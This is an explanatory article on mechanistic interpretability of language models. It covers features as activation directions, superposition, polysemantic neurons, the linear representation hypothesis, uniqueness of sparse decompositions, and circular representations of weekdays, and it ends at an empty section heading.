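# Monosemantic features as directions in a language model's activations, and when a feature counts as active

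## Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction it computes a great many numbers, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Researchers usually describe a model's representations in terms of *features*. In the most common usage, a feature is a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and is active only on the small share of text where that thing occurs. They call such a feature *monosemantic*, though they disagree about how strictly to interpret the word.

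The interest in directions grew out of a disappointment with the more obvious unit, the single neuron.

### What the model computes

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or sometimes single bytes. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list the model computes at one layer for one token is an *activation vector*. In a mid-sized model, this vector is a few thousand numbers long.

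Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between tokens; the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, so that the vector is a running sum, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

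$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is what attention adds at layer $i$, $m^{(i)}$ is what the MLP block adds, and $r^{(0)}$ is the token's initial list of numbers. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it.

The MLP block also has an inside. The standard form, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give it in their survey of the field, is $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ turns the incoming vector $h$ into a much longer one and $b_1$ shifts it. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each number separately, and $W_2$ brings the result back to the length of the residual stream. In the original transformer $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. The long vector between $\sigma$ and $W_2$ is the inner layer of the block, and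 each number in it is the activation of one *neuron*. (The inner layer's list of numbers for one token is an activation vector too, just at a different place in the network.)

### Readings along a direction

An activation vector with three numbers is an arrow in three-dimensional space, and one with four thousand numbers is an arrow in four thousand dimensions. A *direction* is an arrow of length 1, or unit vector. The *projection* of an activation vector onto a direction measures how far the vector points along that direction. It is the dot product of the two, calculated by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results.

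The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A token with activation vector (3, 1, 2) has a projection onto this direction of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6. A token with activation vector (4, −3, 7) has a projection of 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0 because its vector, though longer, is at right angles (*orthogonal*) to the direction.

A single neuron is a special case of a direction. In a layer of three neurons, reading the second neuron's activation is the same as projecting the layer's activations onto (0, 1, 0). Studying neurons therefore means studying a small, rather arbitrary-looking set of directions, and it is not obvious why that set should be special.

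The axes of the residual stream mostly have no special status. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one could apply an invertible matrix to the vectors in such a space and undo it in the weights that come next, which would change all the axes without changing the model's behavior. This doesn't work in the inner layer of an MLP block, because the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change what it does. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a *privileged basis*, and note that it encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

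### Why single neurons disappoint

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic trained about the simplest language model in which such neurons arise, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons in its MLP block. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. The classic earlier example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Barez and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, in which the neuron's activation must be large for two distinct concepts and changing that activation must also alter the model's behavior related to both.

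The Anthropic neuron fires on both bibliographies and Korean text, so a person who sees it fire cannot tell from that alone which one the text is. A concept may also have no neuron of its own. Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with Arabic script among their top 20 text examples and found only one. Of that neuron's 20 examples, one was in Arabic, one was in Cyrillic and 18 were in English. The model does represent Arabic script, but the direction they found for it has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, so someone examining neurons one at a time would have missed it.

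In a recent result more favorable to neurons, Arora and colleagues asked how few neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to pick the right verb after a subject like "The parents" (*are*, not *is*). They left a small set of neurons unchanged and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. That is roughly as small as the sets built from the learned features of sparse autoencoders (small networks that rebuild activation vectors from a few active directions). Neurons had looked far worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP block, after $W_2$, where the individual axes have no special status. Measuring at the inner layer instead made the sets about a hundred times smaller.

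This does support using neurons as a unit for tracing a particular computation, but it is weaker evidence that a neuron has only one meaning. The sentences came from four grammatical templates, so a neuron that helps with verb agreement in them could still fire on HTTP requests elsewhere.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for why training produces neurons like the Anthropic one is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. The features then cannot each have their own neuron, or even mutually orthogonal directions, because a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* of those. But in high-dimensional spaces the number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with *n*. The network can use these instead, though the features then interfere with each other. If two directions have a dot product of 0.1, a feature present at strength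 5 produces a reading of 0.5 along the other direction, even when the other feature is absent.

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to see whether a network would ever accept that price. Its task is to squeeze a list of *n* features into a vector of only *m* numbers and then recover the list. The data are synthetic. Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. The network computes

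$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b),$$

and training minimises the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, in which $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that the network assigns to feature $i$, and the second step is a projection back onto each of these directions, followed by a bias and a ReLU.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it stores depends on how rare the features are. If they are always present, it stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

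Sparse features can share a dimension because they are rarely present together. Suppose two features share one dimension, the first with direction +1 and the second with direction −1. If only the first is present, at strength 0.7, then $h$ = 0.7. Reading back gives 0.7 for the first and −0.7 for the second, which the ReLU turns into 0, so both values are correct. They are wrong only when both features are present and partly cancel. If each feature occurs independently on 10% of inputs, exactly one is present on 18% of inputs and both are present on 1%. Dropping the second feature would lose it on the full 10%. If both features were always present, they would interfere on every input and could not usefully share the dimension.

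The general case works the same way. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2 .$$

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Storing more than *m* features never lowers the linear network's loss. Adding the ReLU changes $W_j\cdot W_i$ in the second term to $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)$ for an input with a single feature at full strength. Negative overlap then adds nothing to the loss, and a negative bias can cancel small positive overlaps as well. As features become rarer, inputs with at most one active feature increasingly dominate the average, and this account becomes more nearly complete.

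In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, for instance, a feature at strength 1 produces readings of −0.81 along the two far directions and 0.31 along its two neighbours. The ReLU removes the negative readings. To remove the positive ones, the trained network uses a slight negative bias, and it lengthens its directions a little to compensate for what the bias subtracts from real signals. The toy network therefore sets weak readings to zero because they are likely to be interference.

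It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a real language model, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. Their network receives a ready-made list of features, which are statistically independent in most of the experiments, but nobody has such a list for English text. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They note that methods for finding feature directions can return interpretable results even without superposition, so the success of those methods doesn't prove that the models use superposition. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it either, because they can arise in other ways.

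### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to more than one feature simply because the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and exactly two features, along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are orthogonal, so the features don't interfere with each other, but the second neuron's activation rises with either one. Measuring along the feature directions instead of the neuron axes would separate the features perfectly.

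The training objective can also make neurons polysemantic, in a less obvious way. Before they settled on decomposing ordinary models, Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition, even networks in which only one neuron can be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this using a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, and data with four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, all four are equally common, and each has a different correct next token. The loss is the usual one for language models, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, averaged over the data.

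Suppose the neuron fires only on A. When it fires, the model predicts A's token with certainty and the loss is zero. In the other three quarters of cases, the model can do no better than assign equal probability to the three remaining tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron instead fires on both A and B, two tokens remain possible whether or not it fires, so the loss is always ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower average loss. Pairing A with C or D would give the same loss, so the objective doesn't favour related pairs.

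Neither example involves a layer with more feature directions than dimensions. An interpreter can recover the rotated features by projecting the activations onto the right directions. The single neuron's output is identical for A and B, so an interpreter can't tell them apart from that output alone. Looking for directions helps only when the activation vector preserves the distinction between features.

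Polysemanticity also depends partly on chance in training. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from a compressed input of 64 numbers. Depending on the learning rate, the networks ended up with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons at the same loss. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features got exactly one monosemantic neuron each. So at least some polysemanticity depends on which solution training happens to reach, though these networks had twice as many neurons as features, which is probably not true of language models. Cammarata went further in 2026, proposing that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalisation across patterns that are in fact related. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) takes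 this proposal as a motivation for studying neurons directly.

Most researchers have nonetheless moved from studying neurons to studying directions, because a direction can pick out a concept that is spread over many neurons, whatever the cause of the spread. Their working definition of a feature is a direction in a layer's activation space, and the feature is active on a token when the activation vector's component along that direction exceeds a threshold.

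## What it means to call a feature a direction

Projecting an activation vector onto a direction produces a number whether or not the direction means anything to the model. Calling the direction a feature is a larger claim. Bricken and colleagues state it as an equation for the whole vector:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector for one token. The vector $b$ is constant, so the features only have to account for the difference between $x$ and $b$. Each $d_i$ is a unit vector that gives the direction of feature $i$, and it is also the same for every token. Only the numbers $f_i(x)$ change. These are the features' activations, which measure how strongly each feature is present on this token. The equation uses ≈ because the sum usually differs slightly from $x$.

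In three dimensions, let $b$ = (1, 0, 0), and suppose two features are active on a token. One has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 5, and the other has direction (0, 0, 1) and strength 2. The sum is (1, 0, 0) + (3, 4, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (4, 4, 2). If the model's actual vector is (4.1, 3.9, 2), the error is (0.1, −0.1, 0).

### Four claims in one equation

This equation is an ordinary matrix factorisation, and one can factor almost any collection of vectors in some way. The conditions attached to the equation make it a claim about language models.

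Features combine by addition. If a text is in French and about medicine, its vector contains the French direction plus the medicine direction. The vector for a French text about law contains the same French direction. A model could instead have used unrelated vectors for the two kinds of French text.

A feature's strength, $f_i$, is the length of its contribution along its direction. Doubling $f_i$ doubles that length without changing the direction. This definition excludes a single feature whose direction changes with its value, as with the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

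Bricken and colleagues compute a feature's strength $f_i$ with a ReLU, so it is never negative, and a feature is either absent or present to some degree. This suits Arabic script, which has no natural opposite. It suits grammatical number less well, because a signed strength would let one direction represent both singular and plural, while the non-negative version needs two features, perhaps pointing in opposite directions like the pairs in the toy network. Barez and colleagues allow any real number in their sum, and Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, argue that it is arbitrary which end of a direction counts as positive. That is true geometrically, but a signed feature could mean Arabic at one end and DNA at the other, which is awkward if the aim is one meaning per feature.

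Few of the terms are non-zero. Without this condition, the equation would have little content, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can build the same vector in infinitely many ways. For example, in a plane with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 4) is 5 times the third direction. It is also 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or any weighted average of these two combinations. Of all these combinations, only 5 times the third direction has a single non-zero term. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a stricter version, which replaces ≈ with exact equality and allows at most $K$ non-zero strengths on any input.

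### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that models represent features this way is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase's popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. It counts 16 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025.

The observation behind it dates from 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a recurrent language model, "king" minus "queen" was roughly equal to "man" minus "woman". Adding a single male-to-female vector to "king" therefore gave a vector near "queen". Researchers turned this into a test. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed b − a + c and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result (the dot product of the two vectors after scaling both to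 length 1). The regularity held for some relations and not for others. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on the original kind of analogy and below 30% on a larger benchmark with more kinds of relation.

That pattern has persisted, and it makes the hypothesis hard to pin down. Its strong form is that *all* the features a network uses are directions, and circular representations count against it. The weak form is that *some* are. Lee and colleagues object that this is hardly a hypothesis, since a failure for one concept wouldn't count against it for any other. They want each claim to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data.

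In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A *linear probe* is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99% at the network's fourth layer. A stone's color depends on both whose stone it is and whose turn it is, in an either-or combination that a weighted sum can't compute. Someone who had tried only black and white would have concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear.

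### A formal version

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) identified three senses in which people were using "linear". A concept might be a shared difference between pairs of vectors, such as those for "king" and "queen"; something a linear probe can measure; or something one can change by adding a vector. A concept that is linear in one sense is not guaranteed to be linear in the others.

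Their formal version starts at the end of the model, where the last layer's vector $\lambda(x)$ for a context $x$ meets an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^{T}\gamma(y)\big).$$

They define a concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as (king, queen) and (man, woman). The concept has a linear representation among the output vectors if all the differences, $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and so on, are positive multiples of one vector $\bar\gamma$. Measurement then follows in one line. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

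$$\lambda(x)^{T}\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda(x)^{T}\bar\gamma ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the pair. The projection of the context onto $\bar\gamma$ is thus the log-odds, up to scale. A probe fitted to data could do worse than this. If French text were mostly about men, the probe might pick up some Frenchness, while $\bar\gamma$ would not.

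Changing the concept takes a different vector, $\bar\lambda$, in the space of contexts. It is the common difference between contexts like "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Adding it raises the odds of the female word. It does not change any concept that can vary freely with gender, such as English versus French, since the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Park and colleagues call such concepts *causally separable*. The vector $\bar\lambda$ has a positive dot product with its own concept's $\bar\gamma$ and a dot product of zero with those of separable concepts.

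Park's group found such directions in LLaMA-2 7B for gender, plurality, translation and country–capital pairs, but not for the relation of a part to its whole. Their later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the formalism to concepts with no natural opposite, like "is an animal".

All this is proof about the last layer only, because it rests on the softmax formula above. Lee and colleagues object to the habit of citing it for the intermediate layers, where the support is empirical. (There is some. Probing and steering for sentiment, for instance, tend to work best around the middle of the network.)

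### Which directions count as orthogonal

Park and colleagues found that a model's predictions don't determine whether two concepts have orthogonal directions. Suppose the output difference for gender is (1, 0), the one for language is (0, 1), and a context vector is (2, 3). The dot products of the context with the two differences are 2 and 3. If we replace every output vector $(a, b)$ by $(a+b, b)$ and every context vector $(p, q)$ by $(p, q-p)$, the gender difference is still (1, 0), the language difference becomes (1, 1), and the context becomes (2, 1). The dot products are still 2 and 3, and those for every other context and word are also unchanged, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But the angle between the two concept directions has changed from 90 to 45 degrees.

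The training loss depends only on the predictions, so it is the same for both versions. An angle therefore means little until someone chooses an *inner product*, the rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one of many possible choices.

Park and colleagues choose a rule that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. Under the assumption that a randomly drawn vocabulary word's value on one such concept carries no information about its value on another, they arrive at

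$$\langle \bar\gamma, \bar\gamma' \rangle = \bar\gamma^{T}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma' ,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. This choice has a real attraction, which is that the vector for measuring a concept and the vector for changing it become the same. It isn't the only choice that satisfies their conditions. One free number per dimension remains, and they set these to 1 for convenience.

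However, a cosine near zero between two concept directions is weak evidence that the model keeps the concepts separate. The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports finding this kind of orthogonality practically everywhere, including places where it shouldn't occur. Lee and colleagues give two likely reasons. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, and rescaling by the inverse covariance can push unrelated vectors even closer to right angles.

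Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish writing $x$ as a sum of features from the evidence usually given for those features. Writing the sum requires no inner product. If one changes the coordinates of $x$, one can change the directions to match and keep the same strengths. The usual evidence, especially cosines, does depend on the choice of coordinates. How freely one can change coordinates without affecting the model's behavior varies by location. In an attention head, one can transform the query vectors by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys, so the angles between query vectors can change while the model's behavior stays the same.

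### Four things people mean by "feature"

So far, "feature" has meant a term in a sum. In practice, people use the word for at least four things, and they can't determine from the equation which one they have found.

The word "feature" sometimes means a property of the input. Lee and colleagues use it this way, for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate in a model. It can also mean a unit of the model's own computation, something like a variable in a program. Often it just means a direction whose activity a person can interpret. Superposition suggests another definition, in which a small network is a noisy simulation of a much larger and sparser one, as Bricken and colleagues describe it, and a feature is whatever would get its own neuron in the larger network.

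These usages correspond to different research methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes researchers who take a network apart and ask what each component does from researchers who start with a human concept and look for the component that matches it. Researchers who start with a concept can treat a feature as a property of the input, while those who take the network apart are looking for units of computation.

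The definitions agree for many concepts, but it is easy to construct a case where they don't. Suppose a layer has four dimensions, and every text is either French or English and either legal or medical. The model writes 1 in the first position for French, in the second for English, in the third for law and in the fourth for medicine, so a French medical text gets (1, 0, 0, 1). Each later neuron reads only one position. Some use the first to choose French words, and others use the fourth to choose medical ones.

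One dictionary for this layer has the directions French, English, law and medicine, with two of them active on every text. Another has the directions French-law, French-medicine, English-law and English-medicine. Its French-medicine direction is (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71), which by itself reconstructs the activation (1, 0, 0, 1) at strength 1.41. Both dictionaries have four directions and reconstruct the activations exactly, but the second needs only one active feature per text, so a method that rewards sparsity would select it.

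French-medicine meets some definitions of a feature but not others. It is a property of the input, and a person can easily interpret its direction, but it is not a unit of this model's computation because nothing downstream uses the combination. A larger network might have a neuron for it if the brand names of drugs sold in France are worth predicting and neither the language nor the subject alone predicts them. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to be predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. This causal requirement doesn't settle whether French-medicine is a feature, because adding its vector would make the output more French and more medical.

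Bricken and colleagues hoped to find a basic set of directions from which the more complex ones can be built, which favours the dictionary of single properties. They took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives one of the partial results on what makes a dictionary special, using an informal analogy to word dictionaries. If you remove a single word but still describe every situation perfectly, some situation will need twice as many words. This result doesn't help choose between the two dictionaries above, because it compares a dictionary with smaller ones and those two are the same size.

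### Interference

Suppose the directions are settled. Reading off a strength by projection still gives the right answer only if the directions are orthogonal. Taking the dot product of $x - b$ with $d_i$, and ignoring the reconstruction error, gives

$$d_i^{T}(x-b) = f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,(d_i^{T} d_j).$$

The sum on the right is the interference familiar from superposition, with one leak for each other active feature.

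The total interference depends on whether the leaks from other active features cancel. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of around 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016, with either sign equally likely. If 50 features are active at strength 1 and their leaks have random signs, the leaks mostly cancel, and the reading for an absent feature is typically about √50/64, or 0.11. If the leaks all had the same sign, the reading would be 50/64, or 0.78, which is hard to distinguish from that of a feature that is present. With random signs, a cut-off at 0.5 would work rather well. In a dictionary of 65,536 random directions, some absent feature would exceed it about once every five tokens.

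The bad combinations greatly increase the number of dimensions needed to read every combination correctly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that, for linear read-out, this number must grow roughly with the square of the number of active features. Classical methods of recovering sparse signals, which can use more elaborate computation, need only linear growth. Adding a bias and a nonlinearity to the probe hardly helps. The total number of features in the dictionary is much less of a constraint, since it can still be exponential in the number of dimensions.

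The same analysis shows that, despite interference, features with similar directions need not be hard to tell apart. Suppose one feature has direction (1, 0) and another has direction (0.8, 0.6), giving a cosine of 0.8. Projecting onto (1, 0) mixes them badly, but the dot product with (1, −1.33) isolates the first feature because it is 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0.8, 0.6). The best vector for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction the feature adds, so sparse autoencoders learn separate encoder directions for reading. However, the reading vector in this example is longer than 1, so it also amplifies any noise, and in a crowded space a reading vector can't be at right angles to every other feature's direction.

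### When a sparse combination is unique

Even with unlimited computation, one might worry that two different sets of features add up to the same activation vector. There would then be no fact about which of them were active. A classical result from the study of sparse signals rules this out when the directions are far enough apart. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. This number is the dictionary's *coherence*. If

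$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1},$$

then no two different combinations of at most $K$ directions give the same vector.

To prove this, suppose two such combinations were equal. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2K$ directions that adds up to zero. The dot product of this sum with $d_i$, the direction with the largest coefficient $c_i$ (again ignoring sign), would also be zero, so the other terms would have to cancel $c_i$ exactly. But there are at most $2K-1$ other terms, and each contributes at most $\mu\,|c_i|$, so together they come to less than $|c_i|$ and cannot cancel it.

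With $K$ = 50, the condition requires every cosine to be below 1/99, or about 0.010. The typical cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions is already above that, at 0.016. Among 65,536 random directions there are about two billion pairs, and the largest cosine will be near 0.1, so the guarantee holds only up to about $K$ = 5.

A cleverer arrangement won't rescue it. For $M$ directions in $n$ dimensions, a result known as the Welch bound puts the largest cosine at no less than

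$$\sqrt{\frac{M-n}{n(M-1)}} .$$

Even with only twice as many directions as dimensions, 8,192 in 4,096, the largest absolute cosine between two directions is at least 0.011. So no dictionary of that size can satisfy the condition for $K$ = 50, regardless of how its directions are spaced or which inner product defines the angles.

The coherence condition is sufficient for unique decompositions but not necessary. It is very conservative because the proof assumes that every leak has the largest possible size and pushes the same way. For random directions, decompositions remain unique at much larger values of $K$ than the condition guarantees. Any 4,096 random directions in 4,096 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1, which means that no combination of them adds up to zero unless all its coefficients are zero. Two different combinations of up to 2,048 directions each therefore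 can't be equal. A dictionary that fails the coherence condition at $K$ = 50 may still have unique decompositions there.

When the condition holds, the right combination of features is also the one with the smallest total strength, and standard optimisation finds it efficiently. Without the condition, that guarantee is lost. Finding the sparsest combination is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Even when only one combination gives the exact vector, a different one can come so close that a small reconstruction error hides the difference. Bricken and colleagues point out that the model can't be solving NP-hard problems between layers. They avoided the most powerful recovery methods partly because those might find features in the activations that the model has no way to read.

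Learned directions are also not random, since related features often have similar directions. The condition depends only on the worst pair, so a single pair with a cosine of 0.5 lowers the guarantee to $K$ = 1 for the entire dictionary. The condition may fail because two features are closely related, even if nothing is wrong with the other sixty thousand.

Passing the test would not show that the directions are the right ones or, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, that each has a single meaning. The theorem takes the dictionary as given and concerns only the strengths. In the example of French and English texts, the four single properties have orthogonal directions, so $\mu$ is 0 and the condition holds for any $K$. The largest cosine between the four pairs' directions is 0.5, and only one pair is ever active, so the condition requires only that $\mu$ be below 1. Both dictionaries therefore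 pass, and each gives every text exactly one decomposition, but the two decompositions differ.

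## Features that a single direction does not capture

The equation $x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$ gives each feature one fixed direction. This is an awkward fit for the days of the week, which come in a cycle, and for the position of a word in a line of text, which can take a hundred values. Researchers have studied both cases in detail. An earlier apparent counterexample, in a network trained on Othello, disappeared when researchers tested whether each piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

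### The Othello exchange

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained the Othello network, an eight-layer transformer, on games without ever showing it a board. They trained one version on about 140,000 real games and another on millions of synthetic ones, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They then fitted a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Two-layer probes did this accurately, while linear probes did much worse. In some situations, the researchers could also control the model's moves by intervening on the board state. The model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

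Nanda and colleagues replied in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable, "black or white" instead of "mine or yours".

A little algebra shows why the two-layer probes succeeded anyway. Let $s$ be +1 for a stone that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's stone, and let $t$ be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The stone is black when $s$ and $t$ are equal, so its color is the product $st$. A weighted sum can't compute this product, but a two-layer probe can, because

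$$st = \mathrm{ReLU}(s+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t) - 1 .$$

Two ReLU units can compute the color from two linear features. The success of the nonlinear probes therefore showed that the activations contained the color information, but some of the nonlinearity was in the probes.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's moves with simple vector arithmetic on the new variables. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) separately found that linear edits to the board representation at certain layers changed the next move. The model apparently starts using the board about halfway through its layers.

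The exchange gives people who think features are directions an easy reply to any failed linear probe, which is that nobody has found the right variable yet. A convincing counterexample therefore needs some reason to think that no choice of separate directions would capture the feature.

### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) allows a feature to have several dimensions and defines when it can be split into smaller ones. A feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates separates it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, for example, while breeds of dog never occur together, so each breed could have its own direction. A feature that can't be split in either way is *irreducible*.

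A circle passes this test. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a first coordinate of 0.6, its second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two coordinates are not independent, and they remain dependent however the circle is rotated. Projecting the circle onto a single direction also loses information. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around the circle, Tuesday and Sunday both have a projection of 0.62 onto Monday's direction.

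Engels and colleagues searched for features that need more than one direction by grouping sparse autoencoder dictionary directions with high cosine similarity. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, projected the results onto planes, and scored each group on how hard it was to split into simpler features. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week (ranked 9th of 1,000 groups), the months of the year (28th) and the years of the twentieth century (15th). They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

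They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about weekdays and 143 of 144 about months. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have a circle for weekdays without being able to do this arithmetic.

For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a circle to the activations on the day or month token. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. When they placed the activation at points that no real day occupies, the angle largely determined which answer Mistral gave.

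The plane found through the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the task. At layer 8 of Mistral, after editing the autoencoder's plane, the model scored the substituted answer an average of 2.0 higher than the original, compared with 2.6 for the fitted circle. At layer 6, the difference was still 2.3 with the autoencoder's plane, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. The circle is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the fitting.

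These experiments are good evidence that later layers get the day of the week from this plane, but they don't show that the model does arithmetic by rotating around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues from the same year, in which Llama represents cyclic concepts in a circle but calculates with them by ordinary base-10 addition.

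### A ring or seven spokes

The activations that Engels and colleagues found for the days of the week sat in seven separate clusters on a circle. But when they gave Mistral phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activations for the first shifted slightly toward Sunday and those for the second toward Tuesday. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

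Gupta and colleagues found little support for the idea that points between the weekdays on the circle represent times of day. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time to a day moved its representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When they steered prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" up to halfway toward the next day, the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not between the weekdays.

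The gaps don't represent uncertainty between days either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed close to the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days, and moved inward along it as the day became less certain. When both days were equally likely, the activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

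Moving along the circle also has uneven effects. When Gupta and colleagues steered at an early layer, the model's behavior hardly changed near each day's position but changed quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier reported smooth changes, but they steered close to the output, where few layers remained to sharpen the changes.

Single directions can partly account for the days of the week. Seven lines from a centre in a plane, with distance representing confidence, look a lot like seven features that each have a direction and a strength. If the days are exactly seven points, they even fail the strict definition of irreducibility, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. (Engels and colleagues use a graded score in practice.) The seven directions are still unusual, because neighbouring ones have cosines of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 in that plane and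 their order follows the calendar. A plain list of seven features would leave out both the angles and the order.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays may also be a poor test of continuity, since there are only seven. Their measure of sensitivity has uncertainties, and the output scores for the weekday names account for a substantial part of the pattern.

### A curve for line length

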